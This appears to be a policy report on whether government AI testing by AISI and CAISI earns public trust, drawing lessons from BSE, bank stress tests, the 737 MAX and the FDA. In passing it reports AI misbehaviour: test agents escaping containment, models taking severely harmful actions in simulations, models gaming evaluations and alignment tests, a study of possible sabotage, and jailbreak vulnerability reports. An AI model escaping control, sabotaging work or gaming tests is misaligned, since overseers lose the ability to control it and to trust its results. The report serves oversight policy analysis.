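AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the systems that detect dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

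OpenAI was more cautious than CEPA, which reported that OpenAI had fixed all the weaknesses before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" the reports and that some had led to each kind of change. It didn't write that it had fixed every reported weakness, or that all the fixes came before launch. The difference matters to someone deciding how much to trust GPT-5, and only OpenAI and AISI know which account is right.

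After AISI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It also acknowledged that much work remained. In its own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, though Anthropic warned that the simulations don't predict real-world behaviour. A 30% rate still means the problem is far from fixed, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about what caused the improvement in newer models.

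Companies have a reason to publish the cases that went well, so these cases can't show how often testing leads to fixes. They do refute the strongest form of the critique, which holds that government testing only lends legitimacy to a release and changes nothing about the product. CAISI found real flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and customers were safer afterward.

### Do people mistake a test for approval?

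Some professionals think AISI has more authority than it does. In April 2026 MLex, which specialises in regulatory news, called AISI a regulator in the headline *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. If MLex's headline writers can make this mistake, ordinary readers probably make it too. Readers who think a regulator examined a product may reasonably assume that it could have blocked the release and chose not to.

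Readers may also imagine a more thorough check than the one that took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as an outside assessment of a company's systems and practices against relevant standards, together with verification of its safety claims, based on deep access to nonpublic information. Many people would expect something close to this from a government inspection. AISI and CAISI do some of it, but much of their work measures what a model can do, and a two-week test of hacking skill isn't an audit of the company.

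The MLex story wasn't reassuring about Anthropic's model, though. AISI had found that Mythos was a "step up" from earlier models in a test of hacking ability, and Anthropic was keeping it from the public. A reader who misunderstood AISI's powers could still be more worried after reading the story.

Politicians can blur the line between testing and approval more effectively than headlines do. On 1 September 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, told Axios "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts the exchange and reports that two days later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk". That designation dated from March, when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

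So within three days Americans heard conflicting messages about whether the government trusted Anthropic. Lutnick praised the company for cooperating, while the Pentagon objected that it hadn't cooperated enough. Neither statement was a finding about a model's safety, but a listener who knew that the Commerce Department tests models could easily mistake Lutnick's praise for one.

Specialists have been much harder to reassure. The day after Astra's launch, the industry analyst Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, noted an unfavourable result from AISI and judged that outside testing added detail but little reassurance. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and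 Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point, since a company can give evaluators access and still leave the public with no evidence to judge.

These are the views of analysts, lawyers and journalists who follow AI closely, which most people don't. It is plausible that the public takes a test as approval, and there is at least one good example of confusion between the two. But nobody has run an experiment to show whether ordinary readers treat "tested" as "passed", so the size of the effect is unknown.

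### Has testing weakened the pressure for rules?

The best evidence that testing can stand in for regulation comes from British ministers. When asked about compulsory testing, Kanishka Narayan could point to AISI's voluntary work with developers. A minister without a testing institute would have found such questions harder to deflect. But the government might have resisted a law anyway, because it also feared losing investment and access to American models.

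Demand for binding rules has nevertheless grown. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of American policymakers, industry leaders and advocates who are calling for independent assessment through state and federal bills, executive action and industry plans. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Large majorities in Britain and the United States still say in polls that tests should be compulsory.

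This makes it hard to argue that testing has made the public complacent. Testing may still have had a calming effect that was outweighed by strong public alarm over the incidents of summer 2026. Demand might have grown even faster without the institutes.

Testing may also make regulation easier to pass. A law that requires tests needs people who can run them, and legislators can more easily make an existing test compulsory than invent one. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which includes evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, shows the difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for presenting a sequence with unstated prerequisites as a list of duties. British campaigners have benefited from already having an institute, since ControlAI could ask people in its poll about mandatory testing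 by an existing body.

There is little public evidence for the further claim by defenders of testing that evaluators helped bring about the new laws. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), so findings evidently reach policymakers fairly often, but only one of those cases involved action that was binding on companies. Evaluators may also have influenced legislators in ways that a count of findings would miss, such as by giving advice.

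The new laws may copy the weaknesses of voluntary testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A compulsory test whose result is secret and requires no response would satisfy campaigners who asked for compulsion but leave most of the original complaint unresolved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had already concluded that evaluations alone were not sufficient.

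Test results can also increase public worry rather than calm it, and many of AISI's have. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* connects AISI's findings on that model with British government preparations for a "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of urgent software repairs as AI exposes more flaws.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that evaluators have too much reason to alarm people. He argues that findings about frightening new abilities attract media attention, which puts pressure on evaluation organisations to produce them. To separate testing from advocacy, he would have government institutes and civil society groups commission tests from firms with no cause to promote. A publicly funded institute needs headlines less than a non-profit seeking donations does, but it still has to justify its budget to ministers.

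Critics have a good answer to the point about alarm. An honest report that a model can't yet do something dangerous may leave people less worried than they should be if the next model can. The British government's December 2025 reassurance about models' spontaneous behaviour, for example, was soon out of date, even if it was accurate at the time. Reports can reduce this problem by describing the trend along with the latest result, as AISI often does.

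Whether testing lulls or alarms people depends partly on what an institute may publish. AISI's reports have done both. While the White House keeps CAISI's reports from the public, their findings can't affect public opinion either way, but officials and developers can still say that CAISI tested a model. The critique is therefore considerably stronger in the United States.

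## How have other public safety tests earned or lost trust?

In the best-documented cases, public safety tests earned trust when officials published bad results about named companies and someone then had to fix the problem. They lost trust when officials set out to calm people, or when a regulator relied on a company's account of its own product. British beef, bank stress tests and the Boeing 737 MAX provide examples of both patterns. None closely matches AI, because the regulators had legal powers and could usually recognise a failure. The beef case is the closest, because officials were reassuring people about a danger that scientists didn't yet understand.

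### British beef

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. A working party of scientists concluded in February 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

Ministers and officials repeated the first part much more than the second. In May 1990 a cat was found to have a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat beef safely. The government kept up this message for almost six years. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease,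 a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry, which published *The BSE Inquiry* in October 2000. He found that the government hadn't lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote, and they had taken some useful precautions, such as a ban on using the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease in human food. But they were so worried about causing a scare that they played down what they didn't know. Phillips concluded that this "campaign of reassurance" was a mistake, and that the public felt betrayed when the news came.

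The campaign also weakened the precautions. The safety of beef depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned organs, and workers who hear that beef is safe anyway have less reason to remove them carefully. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed. Phillips found that officials had failed to explain the possible human risk even to the people enforcing the ban.

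Phillips thought officials could earn trust only by being open, including about uncertainty, and should expect the public to respond rationally. By then the government had handed food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency. Ministers set it up in April 2000 to help restore confidence after BSE (National Audit Office, 2003). The agency is a government department, but an independent board runs it at arm's length from ministers and answers to Parliament.

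Section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999* lets the Food Standards Agency publish its advice, the results of its monitoring and any other information it holds. It must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest. The power covers advice to ministers, and the official commentary on the Act calls this important to the agency's influence and independence. A minister can still reject the advice, but would find it hard to do so without the public noticing. The agency's board has met in public from the beginning, according to its *Our history*.

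Confidence recovered during the UK Food Standards Agency's early years. In its first year, fewer than half of consumers were confident in food safety measures, a level that its chairman, John Krebs, called "unacceptably low" in a statement carried by Just Food. The National Audit Office found that by 2002, 76% of people had heard of the agency, up from 58% in 2000, and 60% were confident in its role. A minister told Parliament that 71% of consumers knew of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it (Hansard, 2002). That is about 57% of all consumers, close to the auditors' figure.

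It's harder to show that openness caused the recovery. BSE was declining in cattle during the same years, so trust might have recovered under a more secretive agency too. Krebs (2005) cites a Norwegian study that found British confidence in food safety was the highest of six countries, but he was describing his own record and admitted that trust is "notoriously difficult" to measure. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* records a fall in trust between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in government was falling generally. The agency was still meeting in public, so openness evidently can't protect a state body from the state's reputation. In *Our Chief Executive's speech to the International Heads of Food Agencies Forum* (2026), the agency's head described trust in British food as high again and "very precious".

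AI testers face the same scientific problem as food regulators did during the BSE crisis, but have fewer remedies. The Food Standards Agency investigated 506 incidents in 2001–02 and issued 47 hazard warnings, some of which told local authorities to remove food from sale. AISI has no power to remove AI models from sale. Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI, because a report of a flaw in a model could help someone exploit it, which isn't true of a report of contaminated meat.

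### Bank stress tests in America and Europe

In a bank stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad recession and how much capital it would have left. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. American and European supervisors both published results for named banks, a little over a year apart, but only the American test did much to raise confidence.

In spring 2009 investors feared that some of the largest American banks were insolvent. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest and on 7 May published each bank's projected losses for each type of loan. Ten banks together needed another $74.6 billion in capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. They had about six months to raise it, and the Treasury had promised to provide it to any that couldn't.

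The European bank stress test of July 2010 covered 91 banks. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the test, reported that only seven were short of capital, by €3.5 billion in total (*Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*, 2010).

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 (53%) | 7 (8%) |
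| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Detail for each named bank | Losses by type of loan | Capital and losses, and in most cases holdings of government debt |
| What happened to banks that fell short | They had to raise capital in about six months, with the Treasury as a backstop | They had to agree a plan with their national supervisor |
| Later events | Nine of the ten met the target in time | Ireland needed a rescue four months later |

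The test was rather gentle, although the high pass rate might also have meant that European banks were sounder. Its adverse scenario assumed that the euro area's economy would shrink by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011, although the EU's had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. Investors mainly worried that governments would fail to repay their debts, yet the test marked down government bonds only where banks held them for trading. The banks' capital also included €169.6 billion of government support. CEBS disclosed all this and warned against complacency, but also said that the results "may appear reassuring".

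The results of the Europe-wide bank test didn't stay reassuring for long. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but in November Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The following March, the Irish central bank tested four banks again with help from an outside firm, BlackRock, and found that they needed €24 billion, nearly seven times the shortfall the earlier test had found in all of Europe.

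Naming the banks was necessary but not enough to earn trust in Europe's stress tests. A 2009 test covered 22 banks without identifying them, and markets "virtually ignored" the earlier European tests, according to Brookings' *The Significance of the Bank Stress Tests in Europe*. The article, written just before the 2010 results, argued that success would require appropriate rigour, transparency and a financial backstop for weak banks. Europe mostly provided the transparency, but much less of the rigour and financial backing.

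The level of detail in bank stress test results also mattered. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2014), Morgan, Peristiani and Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which American banks would fall short, but not by how much. Investors would have learned little from a list of passes and failures. The American supervisors also gave readers a way to judge how harsh the test was. They put the probability of their adverse scenario at roughly 10% for house prices and 15% for growth and unemployment (European Central Bank, 2010).

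In the EU's bank stress tests, openness about bad news didn't necessarily hurt the banks involved. Spain submitted 27 banks, almost its entire banking system, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests* (2010). Five of the seven banks that failed were Spanish, yet Spanish bank shares performed well after the results were published. Several German banks passed but still drew suspicion, much as disclosure theory would predict, because regulators accused them of breaking an agreement to publish their government debt holdings in full (Skinner 2010, citing the Financial Times).

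AISI may be in a similar position to the European supervisors. *Banking's Final Exam* lists weak authority among the reasons the European tests were less well received. CEBS had a small staff, no long record of credibility, and little authority to challenge the information that banks submitted. It could recommend that a bank raise capital but couldn't compel it to.

The American test had flaws too. The Wall Street Journal reported that banks had bargained with the Federal Reserve over the results, and that Citigroup's shortfall fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. The economy also began to recover that summer, which would have helped confidence anyway. Still, actual conditions were milder than the test's scenario. John Dugan, whose agency, the OCC, supervised national banks, said in a statement that losses at the eight large national banks tested were much lower than projected. Despite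 the test's success, he warned against making such disclosures routine. One possible reason is that banks could learn to arrange their accounts to suit a regular published test, just as AI developers could train their models on published questions.

The Treasury's promise of capital probably made it safer for American supervisors to publish bad results, because a remedy was ready on the same day. Announcing that a bank is weak can start a run on it, just as announcing a flaw in an AI safeguard can attract people who want to exploit it. Enough money can cover any bank's capital shortfall, but nobody can promise in advance that engineers will be able to repair a model.

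Bank stress testers also have better ways than AI testers to find out whether they succeeded. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares American, European, Irish and Spanish tests using bank share prices and the price of insurance against default. Testers can see from those prices within days whether investors believe a test. AI has no market for betting on whether a model is dangerous. Most AI harms are also much less clear failures than a bank running out of money.

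### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to let an aircraft fly. It still lost the confidence of other countries over the 737 MAX, so legal power alone doesn't make a test trustworthy.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Those at Boeing knew the aircraft better than outsiders could, but the company wanted it certified quickly to compete with Airbus.

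The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to make small adjustments and later gave it much more power over the tail. It could act on a single sensor's reading, and if that reading was wrong, it could push the nose down repeatedly. FAA engineers didn't have full information about the stronger version, and Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

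A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people.

Investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX faulted both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to assess it properly. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work. A US House committee was harsher in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),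 blaming Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight.

Other regulators' behaviour measures the damage to trust in the FAA better than an opinion poll does. They had normally followed the FAA on American aircraft, but China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and Britain and the European Union did so a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding it. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019. It cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but European officials insisted on checking the changes themselves and did not clear it until January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

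*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws on aviation, drugs and financial auditing to argue that developers are "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves, because of commercial incentives, overfamiliarity and intermittent testing. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates at least the first of these problems. But the claim is too strong for aviation, where American airlines built an excellent safety record over decades when manufacturers did much of the checking. Delegation failed when Boeing changed the plane and the regulator didn't understand the change.

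AI testers run the same risk whenever a developer alters a model late. MPs raised this concern because AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5. AI models also change far more often than aircraft, and the agreed methods for checking them are much newer than aviation's. The crashes of two new aircraft within five months could not be explained away for long, and flight recorders helped investigators find the cause. But if a model helped someone plan an attack, investigators might never discover its role.

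### How the American drug regulator shows its work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives outsiders more to examine than any of these bodies. Drug companies must run clinical trials under its rules, whereas AI testing happens in private, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews, including their disagreements. For difficult decisions, it can also call a public meeting where outside experts question the company and vote.

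The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers' votes, but the public can see when it doesn't. In November 2020 the agency asked eleven advisers whether the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was good evidence that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway the next June, and three of the advisers resigned. Several large hospitals then declined to give it, and its maker later abandoned it. Openness probably reduced trust in that approval, but it also gave doctors good grounds to judge the drug for themselves.

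For most of its history the FDA was much less open about drugs it turned down. In The BMJ, Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of its confidential rejection letters with what the companies told the public. In 18% of cases the company issued no press release, and in another 21% the release matched none of the FDA's stated reasons. The releases included only 14% of the points in the letters. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025. The study suggests that a developer's summary of a confidential government test may be unreliable, even when the developer faces a strict regulator.

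A drug is also easier to test. The pill on sale is the same as the pill in the trial, and researchers can count how many patients recover. The FDA has more difficulty with products that can change. According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring them in use.

### Who has to respond to a finding?

The Belfer Center study, which found few documented company responses to serious AI findings, also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Its conclusion is that AI lacks formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, and that copying them from these industries could make companies' responses more consistent. Some of the ordinary rules in those industries show how large the difference is:

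| Industry | Access | After a bad finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Britain) | Inspectors can enter a business without an appointment | The business must fix what a formal notice lists | Inspectors return and can prosecute |
| Drugs (US) | FDA inspectors can enter factories | The FDA asks for a written answer to a warning letter, usually within 15 working days | The FDA checks the corrections before closing the case |
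| Nuclear energy (US) | Inspectors are based at every power plant | The operator must answer a notice of violation in writing | Inspectors check the repairs |
| Transport (US) | Accident investigators can demand evidence | The transport department must answer each recommendation to it within 90 days | Investigators publish whether the answer is acceptable |
| Finance (US) | Supervisors can examine a bank's books | A weak bank must strengthen its capital | Supervisors can restrict dividends |
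| AI (AISI and CAISI) | The developer decides | No general duty to respond | Testers can retest if the developer cooperates |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that inspectors routinely visit nuclear plants, food businesses and drug factories, but most outside evaluators of advanced AI have had no access to the developer's live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more broadly that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than the paper's other examples, which include consumer products and company accounts.

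The comparison is a little unfair to the academics and non-profits in the study, because a university chemist who finds lead in a toy can't order a recall either. It is fairer to AISI and CAISI, because the public might expect somebody to act on their findings.

The closest precedent for a tester that can't block anything is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, publishes its own findings and keeps a public record of who has acted on its recommendations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) calls this model instructive for AI because the board can get access without a company's cooperation. But the board usually begins work after a crash, when everyone agrees that something went wrong, while an AI tester often has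 to persuade people about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

These duties also depend on knowing what counts as a repair. A food inspector can see whether the mice have gone, and AISI can check whether an old jailbreak still works. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She worries that talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse". A law could require a developer to respond to a finding about loss of control within 90 days, but the testers might have no reliable way to judge whether the response was adequate.

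## What transparency would make the reassurance earned?

Reassurance would be earned if outsiders could find out, for every leading model, whether a government institute tested it, how thoroughly, whether anyone withheld bad results, and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found. Someone independent would also have to check the parts that stay secret. Most of this information would fit on one page and be of little use to an attacker. The difficulty is that an institute would have to commit to publishing before it knew the result, and AISI's 2024 rule commits it to publishing only "a select portion".

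### Was the model tested?

An institute could keep a public register of leading models, listing when it asked for access to each one, when it got access and when it finished testing. If it didn't test a model, the register would give the reason, for example that the developer refused, another government objected or no staff were free. The public learned from press reports that AISI hadn't tested Mythos 5.1 before its launch. A register would have shown this on launch day.

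In 2024, MPs asked the government to name developers that had refused access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that there is still no mechanism for telling Parliament or the public when a developer refuses.

Dates would also settle some arguments about lateness, such as the one over Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the register listed when customers could first use a model and when testers received it, readers could see the gap whatever the company called the product. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a similar timeline for test reports, including who saw the results at each stage and whether the testers ran unreported tests on earlier versions.

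The non-profit tester METR already does a little of this. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations going back to March 2023, and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement. But the list covers only published evaluations, so a refusal or an abandoned test would not appear in it.

The entry for an unreleased model could wait until the developer announces it.

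### How thorough was the test?

"The government tested it" could mean two days of automated questions or two months of expert attacks. The most developed checklist for describing a test is STREAM, short for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

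| Group | What a report should include, for example |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test is about, and what score would rule it in or out |
| Test construction | How many questions there were and how testers graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
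| Baseline | How well people did on the same test |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, and any disagreement about it |

STREAM so far covers only automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend it to tests of hacking. It also grades only how well a test is reported, so a weak test could score well if the testers described it fully.

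Details of a test that look minor can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

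*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against 23 criteria. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, but none of the reports met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they graded the companies against, but they asked the companies to check the grades.

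A hacking score also needs to come with the testing budget and any checks for cheating, both of which OpenAI recommends reporting. In one set of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. Cheating can inflate results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test.

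STREAM describes a single test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence a whole assessment deserves:

| Level | Time | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and actual practice, or anything the company hides |
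| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents and staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Little of importance, if the technology works |

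In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as the highest level in current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. A one- or two-week test by AISI probably reaches level 1 at best, though AISI's longer work on OpenAI's biological safeguards went somewhat deeper.

The level measures confidence in the auditors' conclusion, not the model's safety. Auditors could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. An institute that announced a "level 2 assessment" without giving the result would therefore invite people to assume the model is safe, just as if it had announced only that it ran a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change.

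### Was bad news withheld?

An institute should decide what it will publish, and when, before it sees any results. For instance, it could promise to publish a short summary of every test on the day the model is released, or up to 90 days later if security requires a delay. The developer would have a few days to correct factual errors but could not change or block a conclusion.

When the institute delays publishing results for security reasons, it has to delay good and bad results alike. If it delayed only alarming hacking results, people would soon learn to treat any delay as a bad sign. Holding all hacking results for the same 90 days would prevent this, though good news would also take longer to come out.

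Labelling the withheld results would help too. In the invented example earlier, where the institute withheld half of its results for reasons unrelated to the findings, a model with no published result had a 29% chance of being dangerous. If the institute marked those withheld results "withheld for security", readers could tell them apart from unpublished failures. A labelled model would have a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test, and a model with neither a label nor a published pass would have a 78% chance. The label would reveal no secrets, but it would work this well only if officials applied it without regard to the result.

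Outsiders also need a way to check that the institute didn't change its plan after seeing the result. *Evaluation Cards* suggests a cryptographic commitment. The institute would write a confidential test plan, run it through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publish the code before testing begins. Changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code, so a reviewer later shown the plan could confirm that it was the original. A dishonest institute could still prepare several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, which is another reason to register each test in advance.

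### Did anything change?

After an adverse finding, the developer should publish what it changed, what it left unchanged, and why. The institute should then test again, because otherwise the public has only the developer's word that the changes worked.

In the invented example, the test flagged 180 models, of which 140, or 78%, were dangerous. If developers then repair half of the dangerous ones, 70 of the 180, or 39%, are still dangerous. If a retest is as accurate as the first test, 21 dangerous models and about 105 safe ones pass it, so a model that passes has about a 17% chance of being dangerous.

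That is a big improvement on 78%, but still more than double the 7% for models that pass the first time, so the public record should show on which attempt the model passed. The real figure could be higher if developers block only the exact attack the testers used. It could be lower because testers should find a hazard easier to catch the second time.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar procedure for private testers. The testers would describe each serious problem and the evidence needed to show that the company had fixed it. They would then retest the fix and check whether it had caused related problems elsewhere. If the testers and the company still disagreed, the dispute would stay visible in the record.

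### Who checks the secret material?

Some evidence has to stay secret, so someone other than the institute, its ministers and the developer should read it. The institute could put it in a classified annex for a few legislators or reviewers with security clearance, who would also question the testers and publish a statement on whether the public summary was fair.

Britain already uses two kinds of reviewer for other secret work. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies, and its published reports must state whether the government has removed anything. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government, also reads secret material and reports publicly. Neither is responsible for checking AISI's tests.

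The delay in publishing the committee's report on Russia also shows why reviewers need a publication date that ministers can't move. The committee sent the report to the prime minister in October 2019, but he didn't clear it until after that December's general election, and it came out in July 2020.

US agencies already send Congress some reports with classified annexes, so CAISI could report to the relevant committees in the same way even if the White House kept its results from the public. Few legislators could judge from an annex alone whether a test was any good, so they would need technical staff with security clearances.

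Reviewing redactions has a small precedent in AI. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR also tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) also suggests that a company that leaves a dangerous detail out of its report should show the detail to an independent body, such as a state testing institute, which would add a confirming statement to the report. That works when the institute is checking a company's test, but when AISI has run the test itself, someone else has to provide the confirmation.

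### A public record of a secret finding

Suppose a state institute finds that a new model can break into software used by power stations, and the software's makers need several months to repair the flaw. Naming the software would put people in danger. The institute could still publish a page like this invented one:

| Entry | Public | Secret annex |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Build of 2 March, tested before release | None |
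| Access and time | 15 working days, with safeguards on for some tests and off for others | The testers' names and software |
| Scope | Hacking and chemistry. No tests of biology or of unauthorised behaviour | The questions and the simulated targets |
| Chemistry result | No serious hazard found | Detailed scores |
| Hacking result | One serious hazard found | What the model did, to which software and how often |
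| Developer's response | Delayed the launch by 12 days and added a safeguard | How the safeguard works |
| Retest | In three days, testers couldn't repeat the attack with the new safeguard on. It still worked with the safeguard off | The methods they tried |
| Reason for secrecy | Other companies are still repairing their software. Next review on 1 October | The companies' names |
| Independent check | Two cleared reviewers read the annex and consider this page fair. The developer corrected one date and had no veto | Their detailed comments |

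A reader of this page would know that the model had a serious problem and that the developer had contained it without removing it. Anyone who stole the model or got past the new safeguard could still use the dangerous ability. The reader would also know that nobody had tested the model for biological weapons.

An attacker would learn that the model is good at hacking, but not how to repeat the attack or which software to target. If even the words "one serious hazard found" were too risky to publish, the institute could write "withheld for security" in that row until the review date, as long as it sometimes did the same for harmless results.

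### Secure enclaves and embedded evaluators

Some secrecy problems arise before publication, when a developer doesn't want to hand over its model and an institute doesn't want to reveal its test questions. They can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents other users can't inspect, without the institute seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions.

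*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI supplied a set of biology questions and the code to run them. Anthropic could see the code but not the questions, and AISI couldn't see the model's inner workings. The test took place in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that ran only code both sides had approved and produced certificates to prove it. After setup, the test took under two hours.

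The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. The model's owner could also refuse any question, so an enclave doesn't replace a right of access. It also doesn't make anything public, though its certificates could let an institute prove which test it ran without publishing the questions.

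Embedded evaluators avoid the problem by working inside the company, with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Although Apollo wants to do this work itself, the argument is sound, because a pre-deployment test comes too late for harm that a model does while the company is using it internally.

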